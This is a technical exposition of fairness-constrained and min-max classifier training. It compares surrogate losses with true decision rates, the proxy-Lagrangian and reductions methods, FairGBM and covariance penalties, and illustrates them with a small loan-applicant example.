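Here $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the lowest risk in the class. The minimizability gap $M(\mathcal{H})$ is the difference between that risk and the lowest average loss the learner could reach by picking a different model from $\mathcal{H}$ for each input. For cross-entropy with any number of classes, Mao and colleagues (2023) show that $\Gamma(u) \le \sqrt{2u}$ if $\mathcal{H}$ can give any score to any single input. So if both gaps are zero, the square-root bound holds within the class.

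In the cut-off example, suppose the eight applicants are the whole population. If the bank could set a separate cut-off for each applicant, it could get every decision right, with a cross-entropy as close to zero as it liked. The gaps are therefore large, at 0.45 for cross-entropy and 1/8 for the 0-1 loss. The bound limits the excess error to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.45} - 1/8 \approx 0.82$, which is correct but of little use when the true value is 0.125.

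If $\mathcal{H}$ can give any score to any single input, substituting the definition of the gaps turns the $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound back into the calibration bound. The $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound then shows how much of the shortfall comes from the class, but it isn't tighter. The bounds change for classes with limited scores. For example, Zhong considers linear models whose constant term is at most $B$ in absolute value. With $B = 0.5$, the factor in the hinge loss's linear bound rises from 1 to 2.

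Zhong also points out that nobody can estimate the minimizability gap, since it depends on the unknown data distribution. Cao and colleagues keep the assumption that every function is available, which they consider reasonable because very large networks are so flexible. The assumption seems fair for an unconstrained image classifier, but less so for a scorecard.

### Three arrangements

There are three sensible ways to assign cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss to the two players.

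| Arrangement | Learner's loss | Adversary's loss | Zero-sum | Gradient for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | yes | yes |
| True | 0-1 | 0-1 | yes | no |
| Mixed | cross-entropy | 0-1 | no | yes |

When the adversary changes inputs, both players usually use the surrogate loss, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues. Giving both players the true loss matches the problem people want to solve, but the learner then needs a method other than gradient descent. According to Cotter and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues can keep their fairness game zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, because they assume that a solver for each player already exists. For rate constraints, Cotter and colleagues mix the two losses, replacing the true constraints with smooth ones only where the learner needs a gradient.

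Robey and colleagues argue that the learner and the adversary should use different losses for input changes too. The learner can safely minimise an upper bound on the error, because lowering the bound limits the error. But an adversary that maximises an upper bound may raise it without causing any errors.

### Two groups of ten predictions

Which group the adversary chooses can depend on its loss, as an example with two classes shows. In group A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 in all ten cases, so all ten decisions are right. The average cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$. In group B, the correct class has a probability of 0.99 in nine cases and 0.1 in the tenth. The tenth decision is wrong, so the error rate is 10%, but the average cross-entropy is 0.239.

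The adversary starts with a weight of 1/2 on each group and takes one exponentiated-weight step. It multiplies each weight $q_g$ by $e^{L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and the step size is 1, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1:

$$q_A^{CE} = \frac{e^{0.511}}{e^{0.511} + e^{0.239}} \approx 0.567, \qquad q_B^{01} = \frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0} + e^{0.1}} \approx 0.525.$$

With cross-entropy, the adversary puts more weight on group A, even though that group has no errors. With the 0-1 loss, it puts more weight on group B. It also shifts weight more slowly, because the groups' error rates differ by 0.1 while their cross-entropies differ by 0.27. An engineer who changes the adversary's loss should therefore expect to retune the adversary's step size.

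Now suppose the learner can choose between the current model and two others. One raises group A's probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8. The other corrects the error in group B by raising the probability of 0.1 to 0.51, but lowers group A's probabilities to 0.55.

| Model | Cross-entropy, A | Cross-entropy, B | Worst-group cross-entropy | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.511 | 0.239 | 0.511 | 10% |
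| More confident about A | 0.223 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 10% |
| Error in B corrected | 0.598 | 0.076 | 0.598 | 0% |

The only model without errors has the highest worst-group cross-entropy. In the surrogate arrangement, the learner picks the more confident model, which still makes the error in group B. Letting the learner randomise hardly helps, because the best mixture uses the more confident model about 97% of the time.

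In the mixed arrangement, the learner also begins with the more confident model, because it has the lowest cross-entropy at equal weights. But group B's error keeps raising B's weight. After nine steps, this weight is 0.71, high enough that the corrected model has the lowest weighted cross-entropy. Both error rates are then zero, and the weights stop changing.

There is also a case for the cross-entropy adversary, although the example favors the 0-1 adversary. Group B's 10% error rate comes from one wrong decision, and ten examples are too few to estimate the error rate on new data reliably. If group A's probabilities of 0.6 are accurate, about four in ten similar decisions will be wrong, and the group's perfect record so far is luck. Cross-entropy would then correctly direct attention to group A. The case for a 0-1 adversary is strongest when the groups are large enough for their error rates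 to be reliable.

### An upper bound carries through the maximum

One guarantee holds however the adversary works. It rests on the fact that cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is never below the 0-1 loss. Write $J_{01}$ and $J_{CE}$ for the same objective with the two losses. If the objective averages losses with non-negative weights, then $J_{01}(\theta, a) \le J_{CE}(\theta, a)/\ln 2$ for every move $a$, including the move that is worst for the 0-1 loss. Therefore

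$$\max_a J_{01}(\theta, a) \le \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\max_a J_{CE}(\theta, a).$$

The two maxima may occur at completely different moves by the adversary. The inequality covers weights on groups, weights on single examples and changes to inputs. It also isn't specific to cross-entropy, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that some positive multiple of any calibrated loss lies above the 0-1 loss.

A constraint on the gap in acceptance rates involves subtracting one group's rate from another's, so replacing both rates with upper bounds doesn't give an upper bound on the gap. The learner needs an upper bound for the first rate and a lower bound for the second.

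The bound is often loose. In the two-group example, it limits the current model's worst-group error to at most $0.511/0.693 \approx 74\%$, but the actual error is 10%. For the corrected model, the limit is 86% and the actual error is zero.

Once the worst-case cross-entropy exceeds $\ln 2$, the bound gives no information. For the eight loan applicants, with an adversary that can move any score by 1.2, the worst-case cross-entropy is 1.02, so the bound limits the error rate to 147%, while the true worst case is 5/8. With many classes, the problem starts earlier in training. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, more than three times $\ln 2$.

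Robey and colleagues write that using a surrogate loss for both the learner and the adversary voids all guarantees on robustness. That is a little too strong, since a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.07 limits the worst-case error to about 10%. Their objection has more force in practice, because the bound requires the true maximum of the cross-entropy, and a gradient-based attack on a neural network may find a much lower value. When the maximum is taken over a handful of groups, it is easy to compute exactly, but it covers only the examples at hand.

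### Why the calibration bound does not carry through

Worst-case cross-entropy gives an upper bound on worst-case error, but a model with nearly the lowest worst-case cross-entropy can have a worst-case error well above the minimum, even when the learner can use any function of the input.

Suppose 90% of group A and 30% of group B repay, and the application forms are identical, so the model has to give everyone the same score. Accepting everyone gives error rates of 10% for A and 70% for B, and refusing everyone gives 90% and 30%, so accepting everyone has the lower worst-group error. But worst-group cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of repayment is exactly 0.5, because raising it increases group B's cross-entropy and lowering it increases group A's. The score is then 0, a tie that the bank breaks by refusing everyone, and the worst-group error is 90%. The tie-breaking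 rule isn't really the cause, because a score slightly below zero has almost the same cross-entropy and leads to the same decisions.

The adversary causes this failure by making the labels as unpredictable as it can. With a weight of 1/3 on group A and 2/3 on group B, half of the weighted applicants repay. Calibration does not constrain the score when $\eta = 1/2$, so the theorem does not help at the point the adversary chooses. Input changes can cause a similar failure, and Frank notes that no convex loss is consistent under such changes on every data distribution.

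### The price of the mixed arrangement

The mixed arrangement avoids some of these problems, but the game is no longer zero-sum. In a zero-sum game where $J$ is convex in the learner's move and linear in the adversary's, the minimax theorem applies under mild conditions, so the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter. The two players can then find a solution by improving their moves separately.

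To see why, let the players make moves $\theta_t$ and $q_t$ over $T$ rounds. A player's regret is how much worse it did on average than with the best single move in hindsight. If the adversary's regret is at most $\varepsilon_A$ and the learner's at most $\varepsilon_L$, then

$$\max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_t J(\theta_t, q) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t J(\theta_t, q_t) + \varepsilon_A \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_q J(\theta, q) + \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_L.$$

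The left-hand side is the worst-case loss of a randomised classifier that picks one of the $T$ models uniformly at random. As the regrets shrink, this loss approaches or falls below the lowest worst-case loss of any single model.

The argument works because the same sum of losses appears in both players' regret, which lets us combine the two inequalities. We can't do this when the adversary's regret uses the sum of 0-1 losses and the learner's uses the sum of cross-entropies. Dividing the cross-entropy by $\ln 2$ lets us combine them again, but the result is another upper bound and doesn't show that the classifier is close to the best possible.

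Losing the theorem matters less for neural networks than it may seem. Their losses aren't convex in the parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to single networks even in a zero-sum game. Cotter and colleagues point out that training with multipliers on a non-convex problem may oscillate between solutions and never converge.

The mixed arrangement can oscillate on very simple problems too. With the identical application forms, a learner that minimises the weighted cross-entropy accepts everyone when group A's weight is above 1/3 and otherwise refuses everyone. Accepting shifts weight to B and refusing shifts it back to A, so with a step size of 1 the bank soon starts alternating between the two policies and never stops. Any single model from this run has a worst-group error of 70% or 90%. But drawing one of the two policies at random for each decision gives both groups a 50% error rate,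 which is the best any classifier can do here.

The random draw works so well because the learner can use any function of the input. For fixed weights, the learner's problem no longer contains a maximum, so the calibration bound applies again. If each round's weighted cross-entropy is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the weighted error is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its minimum, and the learner is almost playing the true zero-sum game. This reasoning fails for a restricted class, because the model with the lowest weighted cross-entropy may make far more errors than the best model in the class. For rate constraints, Cotter and colleagues instead rely on a weaker kind of equilibrium, designed for players with different losses.

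## Fairness constraints: setting the penalty by the true rates

Cotter and colleagues call their version of the mixed arrangement the proxy-Lagrangian. The adversary sets the penalty on each constraint by counting decisions, while the learner minimises smooth upper bounds on the violations. The method has a theoretical guarantee even though the game isn't zero-sum, but the guarantee is stronger for fairness than for accuracy.

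### Writing a gap as a sum

The learner's smooth function should lie above the true violation, so that a model that satisfies the smooth version also satisfies the real limit. A gap is awkward because it subtracts one rate from another. Cotter and colleagues avoid the subtraction by writing rate constraints with non-negative coefficients $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, p^+(D_j) + \beta_j\, p^-(D_j) \le \kappa.$$

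Here $p^-(D)$ is the share of $D$ that the model rejects. Suppose group A's acceptance rate may exceed group B's by at most 0.1. Accepted and rejected shares add up to 1, so this limit is the same as $p^+(D_A) + p^-(D_B) \le 1.1$. An upper bound on each term then gives an upper bound on their sum.

The hinge loss gives the bounds by replacing each acceptance with $\max(0, 1+f)$ and each refusal with $\max(0, 1-f)$, where $f$ is the score. The table applies this to the eight loan applicants, first with their original scores and then after training has raised the scores of B2 and B3 to 0.1, so that the bank accepts both.

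| Model | Measure | Group A accepted | Group B refused | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | true rates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Present | hinge | 1.625 | 1.4 | 1.925 |
| B2 and B3 accepted | true rates | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| B2 and B3 accepted | hinge | 1.625 | 1.2 | 1.725 |

The second model is well within the limit, but its hinge violation has barely fallen. An adversary that counts decisions therefore starts to lower the penalty, whereas one that used the hinge would keep raising it.

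Many other goals can be written in the same form. A company replacing an old model can cap the share of decisions that change, or require accuracy in every region to be at least as high as the old model's. Cotter and colleagues prefer such limits to penalties with hand-picked weights because a requirement of 80% recall in India, for example, means the same thing whether it is the only requirement or one of a hundred. They warn engineers to be careful about how they express the slack, because if each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate.

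### Two payoff functions

With $m$ constraints, the adversary holds $m+1$ non-negative weights that sum to 1. One of them, $\lambda_0$, belongs to the training loss $R(\theta)$, which is now a smooth loss such as the average hinge loss or cross-entropy. The others belong to the constraints. As before, $v_k(\theta)$ is the true violation of constraint $k$. Its proxy constraint, $\tilde v_k(\theta)$, is the smooth upper bound. The learner minimises

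$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(\theta,\lambda) = \lambda_0 R(\theta) + \sum_{k=1}^m \lambda_k \tilde v_k(\theta),$$

and the adversary maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta,\lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^m \lambda_k v_k(\theta).$$

The training loss doesn't appear in the adversary's payoff. If the model satisfies every constraint with slack, the adversary does best by putting all its weight on $\lambda_0$, which leaves the learner free to work on accuracy. If the model violates a constraint, the adversary moves weight to it.

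In each round of training, the program computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ on a batch of examples and uses it to update the model. It also counts the decisions in the batch to estimate each $v_k$, and updates the weights from those counts. For the bank's current model, the hinge term pushes down the scores of A1, A2 and A3 and pushes up those of B2, B3 and B4. It pushes up B4's score even though B4 would default, because a limit on acceptance rates doesn't depend on labels, and only the training loss pushes that score down.

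### What the theorem guarantees

Training produces a randomised classifier $\bar\theta$ built from the models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ of all $T$ rounds. It draws each model with probability proportional to that round's $\lambda_0$, so it seldom uses models from rounds in which the adversary put most of the weight on the constraints.

Suppose the learner's average payoff is within $\varepsilon_L$ of what the best single model would have achieved against the same weights. Suppose also that the adversary's swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, is at most $\varepsilon_A$. With $\bar\lambda_0$ for the average of $\lambda_0$ over the rounds, Cotter and colleagues prove that

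$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_k(\bar\theta)\right] \le \frac{\varepsilon_A}{\bar\lambda_0} \quad\text{for every } k,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\bar\theta)\right] \le \inf_{\theta:\ \tilde v_k(\theta)\le 0 \text{ for all } k} R(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon_L+\varepsilon_A}{\bar\lambda_0}.$$

The first inequality means that, on average over the random draw, the classifier nearly satisfies every real constraint, as measured by counting decisions. The second compares its training loss only with models that satisfy the stricter proxy constraints, so it leaves out any model that meets the real limits but fails the hinge version, even a much better one. The guarantee for the training loss is therefore no better than if both players had used the hinge. The hope is that the larger set of models that meet the real limits contains a better one, and that training finds it. The comparison is also in terms of $R$, so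 it doesn't directly limit the error rate.

Both bounds require $\bar\lambda_0$ to be bounded away from zero. If some model satisfies all the proxy constraints by a margin of $\gamma$, and the training loss varies by at most $B$ over the available models, then $\bar\lambda_0 \ge (\gamma - \varepsilon_L - \varepsilon_A)/(\gamma + B)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and both regrets at 0.001, $\bar\lambda_0$ is at least 0.089, and the classifier exceeds each limit by at most about 0.011.

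Regrets that small take a long time to reach. The theorem's rate for the adversary is

$$\varepsilon_A = 2V\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln(m+1)}{T}},$$

where $V$ is the largest possible violation. With four constraints and $V=1$, a regret of 0.001 requires about 32 million rounds. After 5,000 rounds the formula still gives 0.08, which permits violations of eight percentage points even if $\bar\lambda_0 = 1$. Practical runs do much better than this, so their success owes little to the theorem's numbers.

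### Why the adversary needs low swap regret

Ordinary (external) regret compares the adversary's payoff with that of the best fixed set of weights. Swap regret compares it with the payoff the adversary would have received by applying the best fixed rule for moving weight, such as always moving the weight on the training loss to constraint 3.

The fairness guarantee follows from that kind of rule in one step. Moving all the weight from the training loss to constraint $k$ would have gained the adversary an average of $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lambda_{0,t}\, v_k(\theta_t)$. Because the adversary has low swap regret, this gain is at most $\varepsilon_A$. Dividing by $\bar\lambda_0$ turns the average into the randomised classifier's expected violation of constraint $k$, which gives the first inequality.

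Low external regret for the adversary would imply only that the average violation of constraint $k$ is not much above the average penalty the adversary collected. In a zero-sum game, the learner's low regret would limit that penalty. Here the learner minimises the proxies instead, so the true penalty need not be close to zero.

The proof for the training loss uses the rule that moves all the weight onto $\lambda_0$. That rule would give the adversary a payoff of zero, so the adversary's actual average payoff is at least $-\varepsilon_A$. The proxies lie above the true violations, so the learner's average penalty is also at least $-\varepsilon_A$. The second inequality then follows from comparing the learner with a fixed model whose penalty is zero or less in every round. The comparison is stricter because the learner's penalty is computed from the proxies, so the fixed model has to satisfy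 the proxy constraints.

To keep swap regret low, the algorithm stores a square table $M$ with $m+1$ columns, each summing to 1. Column $i$ specifies where to move the weight on $i$. The algorithm chooses the weights $\lambda$ that this movement leaves unchanged, so $M\lambda = \lambda$. After each round, it multiplies the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ by $e^{\eta v_j \lambda_i}$, with $v_0 = 0$ and step size $\eta$, and rescales the columns to sum to 1. If the bank starts with two equal weights and a step size of 1, a violation of 0.4 raises the weight on the constraint from 0.5 to 0.55.

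The theorem assumes that the learner has an optimisation oracle, a procedure that takes any non-negative combination of the training loss and the proxies and returns a model for which the combination is within a fixed distance $\rho$ of its minimum. No such procedure is known for neural networks, so practitioners use gradient descent without a guarantee. For a linear model with hinge proxies, the learner's problem is convex and gradient descent suffices.

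### When no model satisfies the proxies

Limiting the gap in both directions reveals a problem with the comparison in the theorem. The bank needs $p^+(D_A) + p^-(D_B) \le 1.1$ and $p^+(D_B) + p^-(D_A) \le 1.1$. With hinge proxies, the two left-hand sides add up to the average of $\max(0,1+f) + \max(0,1-f)$ over group A plus its average over group B. The expression being averaged is at least 2 for any score $f$, so the sum is at least 4, but the constraints require it to be at most 2.2. No model can satisfy both constraints with these proxies, even one that gives every applicant the same score and so has no gap.

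In this case, the second inequality compares the classifier with an empty set of models, so it doesn't bound the classifier's loss. The lower bound on $\bar\lambda_0$ also disappears, so the fairness inequality still holds but is useful only if $\bar\lambda_0$ stays large. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, suggest monitoring this weight during training, which seems wise for any two-sided limit.

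One-sided limits are easier to satisfy. A model meets a hinge version of "accept at least 95% of the people who would repay" if it gives nearly all of them a score of 1 or more. A ramp proxy, which is flat for scores above 1 and below -1, can also satisfy the two-sided limit, but it makes the training problem non-convex.

### Shrinking the mixture

A classifier that draws from thousands of networks is impractical to store or audit. Cotter and colleagues reduce it with a linear programme. They measure the training loss and the true violations of every saved model, and then choose the probabilities $p_t$ that solve

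$$\min_p \sum_t p_t R(\theta_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t p_t v_k(\theta_t) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } k,$$

with the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, provided that the region isn't empty. Each corner of this one has at most $m+1$ non-zero probabilities, one more than the number of constraints. In practice, they search for the smallest $\epsilon$ of at least zero that some mixture can meet.

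Suppose the bank's run has saved three models: one that refuses everybody, the present model and a perfect classifier. If $R$ is the error rate, a uniform mixture of the three has an error rate of 33% and an average gap of 0.08. The linear programme drops the model that refuses everybody, and gives the perfect classifier a probability of 0.8 and the present model 0.2. The average gap is then exactly 0.1, with group B ahead, and the error rate is 7.5%.

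The shrunk mixture can't be worse than the original on the data used to choose it, because the original mixture was one of the options. It is often much better, since it discards the poor models from early in training. Turning the remaining mixture into a single model is a separate step.

### Test results

Cotter and colleagues compared training methods on seven tasks. Three use public data: Bank Marketing (who will sign up for a bank's product), Adult (who earns over $50,000) and COMPAS (who will reoffend). The other four come from Google and include matching business listings, recognising searches where the user wants a map and filtering out irrelevant search results. The table gives the test error in percent, followed by the largest violation in percentage points. A negative violation means the model met every limit. The three constrained columns all use shrunk mixtures.

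| Task | No constraints | Hinge for both players | True rates, swap regret | True rates, external regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.4 / 1.5 | 9.5 / −0.3 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 9.5 / −0.2 |
| Adult | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.4 / 0.3 | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.3 / 0.6 |
| COMPAS | 31.1 / 10.8 | 36.8 / 2.8 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 31.5 / 1.5 |
| Business matching | 15.2 / 23.6 | 25.4 / 2.8 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 20.6 / 7.5 |
| Map searches | 31.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 / 3.1 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 31.0 / 2.3 |
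| Result filtering | 27.6 / 32.3 | 33.7 / −0.1 | 32.4 / 1.3 | 32.4 / 0.7 |

Setting the penalty by the true rates clearly helps on COMPAS and map searches, where it gives lower error and smaller violations than using the hinge. On business matching and result filtering, it gives lower error but larger violations. Whether 19.8% error with a violation of 9 points is better than 25.4% error with a violation of 2.8 points depends on how strictly the limit must be met. The differences on Bank Marketing are too small to mean much, especially without error bars.

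On the training data, the external-regret version has lower error than the hinge on all six tasks, with no larger violation on any of them. So the adversary that counts decisions solves the stated problem better, but loses some of its advantage on new data. Cotter and colleagues explain why using their earlier experiment on Adult, which required each group's true positive rate to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the rate for Black people was 82% of the overall rate on the test data. With the hinge for both players, it was 111%, and the error rose from 14.2% to 15.5%. When the adversary used the true rates, it was 94.9%, just short of the limit, and the error stayed at 14.2%. The hinge leaves a large safety margin by accident. An engineer who wants a margin can instead choose its size by tightening the limit while still counting decisions.

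Small groups make the shortfall worse. In the table, the swap-regret version on Adult has the same test violation as training without constraints, although its training violation is only 1.8 points. The limit for Black people relied on just 345 positive training examples. The business matching task has limits for 16 countries, some of which have very little data.

Cotter and colleagues call the comparison with the hinge inconclusive in their discussion, but in their conclusion they list the benefit of counting true decisions as the clearest experimental finding. The training results support that finding, but the test results are closer to inconclusive.

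Choosing which single model to keep from a run matters as much as choosing a loss. On Bank Marketing, no age group's positive rate was allowed to exceed the overall rate by more than two points. The last model from the hinge run always predicts the more common answer, so all its positive rates are zero and it satisfies every limit, but its error is 11.4%. The best single model from the hinge run has an error of 9.55%, and the best one when the true rates set the penalty has an error of 9.32%. Most of the difference between 11.4% and 9.32% therefore comes from picking the best model instead of the last one.

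To pick the best model, Cotter and colleagues rank the saved models by loss and by largest violation, score each model by the worse of its two ranks, and choose the one with the best score. The last model was strictly worse than the best one on four of the seven tasks. On COMPAS, error and violations kept swinging during training, so stopping at an arbitrary step is risky.

### The simpler version

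The external-regret version drops the table $M$ and the weight on the training loss. The learner takes gradient steps on $R(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k \tilde v_k(\theta)$, and after each step the program updates

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\, v_k(\theta)\big)$$

from the counted violations. Anyone implementing it from the paper should know that the caption to the pseudocode swaps the players' roles. The paper's advice to practitioners has them the right way round, with the smooth constraints for the learner and the counts for the multipliers.

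This version has no theorem behind it, but it performs about as well. Its test violations are usually slightly smaller and its errors slightly larger, and it was clearly worse only on map searches. Cotter and colleagues recommend either the swap-regret version with a shrunk mixture or this one with the best single model. On COMPAS, the second option had an error of 31.0% and met every limit, whereas the unconstrained model had an error of 31.1% and a violation of 10.8 points. The simpler version looks like the sensible place for most engineers to start.

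### Reducing fairness to weighted examples

Agarwal and colleagues prove a stronger theorem by assuming a stronger oracle, a cost-sensitive classification algorithm. Their learner gives it a cost for accepting and a cost for refusing each example, and it returns the model with the lowest total cost. The multipliers affect only these costs, so the algorithm doesn't have to be modified to handle the fairness constraints.

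For demographic parity, their constraints compare each group's positive rate with the overall rate. If a group has net multiplier $\lambda_g$ and makes up a share $s_g$ of the data, accepting one of its members adds $\lambda_g/s_g - \sum_h \lambda_h$ to the loss on that example. Each group contains four of the eight applicants. With $\lambda_A = 0.3$ and $\lambda_B = 0$, accepting someone from group A adds 0.3 to the loss, and accepting someone from group B subtracts 0.3. For a repayer in group A, the loss is 0.3 for accepting and 1 for refusing. Only the difference affects the choice, so the repayer becomes an ordinary positive example with weight 0.7. Repayers in group B get weight 1.3. Defaulters get weight 1.3 in group A and 0.7 in group B.

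Larger multipliers can reverse a label. With $\lambda_A = 1.2$, accepting a repayer in group A adds 1.2 to the loss, while refusing adds 1. The algorithm therefore treats this person as a negative example with weight 0.2.

The adversary raises the multipliers on violated constraints by exponentiated steps, with a cap $B$ on their sum. After each round, the program checks how much either player could still gain by changing its average move, and stops when that amount is at most $\nu$. The resulting randomised classifier has an error rate within $2\nu$ of that of the best randomised classifier that meets the true limits, and it exceeds each limit by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. Both bounds also include a term for sampling error. Unlike the proxy-Lagrangian theorem, this guarantee uses the true constraints and the true error rate for both classifiers being compared.

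However, the oracle has to minimise a weighted 0-1 loss, which is intractable in the worst case even for linear models. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used standard weighted implementations of logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which train on smooth losses, so they also used a mixed arrangement. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement unless minimising the surrogate gives a classifier whose weighted 0-1 loss is close to the minimum.

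Even with a surrogate, the reduction has an advantage over hinge or cross-entropy proxies because it subtracts opposing costs before smoothing. For a repayer in group A with an extra acceptance cost of 0.3, the proxies add the full penalty for refusing to 0.3 of the penalty for accepting. With cross-entropy, that sum is lowest when the predicted probability of repayment is 0.77. The reduction leaves only a penalty of 0.7 for refusing, so no opposing penalty pulls the score back toward the threshold.

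On four datasets, the reduction mostly matched or beat methods that adjust the data before training or the decisions afterwards, but it trains a new model in every round. With two groups and demographic parity, a bank can instead try a one-dimensional grid of multipliers and keep the model it prefers. With four groups, the grid has three dimensions, or six for equalised odds, which also compares false positive rates. Agarwal and colleagues think searching either of these larger grids would take too much computation.

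### Setting the multipliers on validation data

Cotter and colleagues tune the multipliers on data held back from training, as engineers usually do with settings such as the learning rate. The learner minimises its loss and the proxies on the training set, and the adversary counts violations on a separate validation set. Although the two players now use different data as well as different losses, the proof for the proxy-Lagrangian still applies, with extra terms for sampling error.

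The sampling error in the constraints no longer depends on the complexity of the model. Suppose the adversary may use only a finite list of weightings. For each weighting, the oracle chooses one model using only the training data, so the validation set has to give reliable counts for only a finite list of models. The length of that list depends on the number of constraints and how finely the weightings are spaced. With four constraints, 10,000 validation examples and plausible constants, the bound on this sampling error is about 4.6 percentage points for constraint losses with a range of 1, however large the network. For small groups, the range is greater and the bound is correspondingly weaker.

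Cotter and colleagues tested the idea by giving each player half of the training data, and compared this with a baseline that gave both players all of it. These are averages over 100 splits for the swap-regret version, again with test error in percent and the largest violation in points.

| Task | Both players use all the data | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3 / 2.2 | 19.9 / −0.8 |
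| Business matching | 22.2 / 7.3 | 22.1 / 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6 / 1.1 | 16.9 / 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3 / 3.8 | 37.8 / 0.4 |

Violations fell on three of the four tasks, while errors rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Halving the learner's data probably accounts for much of that increase. Cotter and colleagues also deliberately used larger networks than these tasks need, so that overfitting would show. A bank with plenty of data and a firm legal limit would likely accept the higher error, but one with a few thousand records might do better to train on all of them and tighten the limit a little.

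### Boosted trees

Lenders and fraud teams often use gradient-boosted decision trees, which build a model by adding one small tree at a time. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adapts the simpler version of the proxy-Lagrangian to these models. Each new tree fits the negative gradient of the training loss plus the weighted proxies, and training then updates the multipliers using the true violations. The proxies use cross-entropy, so a missed repayer with score $f$ contributes $\ln(1+e^{-f})$. The first $t$ trees of the final model make up the model from round $t$, so storing a mixture of all the rounds takes no extra memory.

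Cruz and colleagues write that the mixture has known bounds on loss and fairness. The theorem of Cotter and colleagues doesn't supply these bounds, because FairGBM updates its multipliers to minimize external regret and because its proxy for a gap, a difference between two smooth rates, can be smaller than the true gap. Among the eight applicants, the bank refuses none of the repayers in group A and two of three in group B, a gap of 0.67. The average proxies are 0.22 and 0.64, a gap of only 0.42. FairGBM is best understood as a heuristic that uses the true rates to correct for this kind of error.

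The heuristic worked well. One test used ACSIncome, a census dataset with 1.6 million rows and a modern replacement for Adult. The aim was equal false negative rates for men and women, with 100% as a perfect fairness score. FairGBM scored 99.3% on fairness and 81.7% on accuracy, compared with 74.6% and 81.1% for ordinary boosting and 93.8% and 81.6% for the reductions method. Training all the models took 10 hours for FairGBM and 99 hours for the reductions method. Each reductions run was limited to ten rounds to keep the number of models equal. More rounds might have improved its fairness but would have taken even longer.

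Available software also restricts the choice of method. When Cruz and colleagues wrote, Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library, which implements the proxy-Lagrangian, worked only with neural networks. Microsoft's Fairlearn, which implements the reductions method, accepted boosted trees, but its randomised classifier returned only yes or no. That made it unsuitable for their fraud dataset, because the business needed a score with an adjustable cut-off to keep the share of honest customers blocked to at most 5%. On this dataset, FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud with a fairness score of 87.5%, while ordinary boosting caught 61.1% with a fairness score of 66.6%. Fairlearn's grid search, which does return a score, reached a fairness score of 98.4% but caught only 23.7% of the fraud.

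## Fairness penalties that use only a smooth substitute

Many practitioners replace each true rate in the fairness term with an average of some smooth function of the score, add the result to cross-entropy and run gradient descent, so training never uses the true rates. A model can satisfy such a term and still be very unfair. But theory from November 2026 shows that even the crudest substitute can lead to the right decisions, under conditions that a bank may or may not meet.

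### Equal average scores

The best-known substitute is the covariance between group membership and score. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, introduced it for logistic regression and support vector machines. Let $z_i$ be 1 for members of group A and −1 for members of group B, with average $\bar z$. The learner minimises its usual loss while keeping

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (z_i - \bar z)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

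close to zero. For a linear model this constraint is linear in the parameters, so the training problem stays convex. If group A makes up a share $\pi_A$ of the data, the covariance equals $2\pi_A(1-\pi_A)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores.

Equal average scores don't imply equal positive rates. Suppose the scores are (3, −1, −1, −1) in one group and (1, 1, 1, −3) in the other. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the positive rates are 25% and 75%. The covariance can also be nonzero when the positive rates are equal. Scores of (3, 3, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −3, −3) give both groups a positive rate of 50%, but their averages are 1 and −1, so a tight limit on the covariance would rule this model out.

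Among the eight loan applicants, the average score is 0.625 in group A and −0.275 in group B. Raising B1's score from 1.5 to 5.1 makes the averages equal. B1 repays, so this change also lowers the cross-entropy. It doesn't change any decisions, so the gap in acceptance rates is still 1/2.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, give similar examples. In one dataset the surrogate gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.25, and in another the surrogate gap is 0.5 and the true gap is 0. The problem extends beyond covariance. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that models satisfying many of the relaxed constraints then in use can be "surprisingly unfair". They propose a strongly convex training problem with a guarantee on the fairness of its solution.

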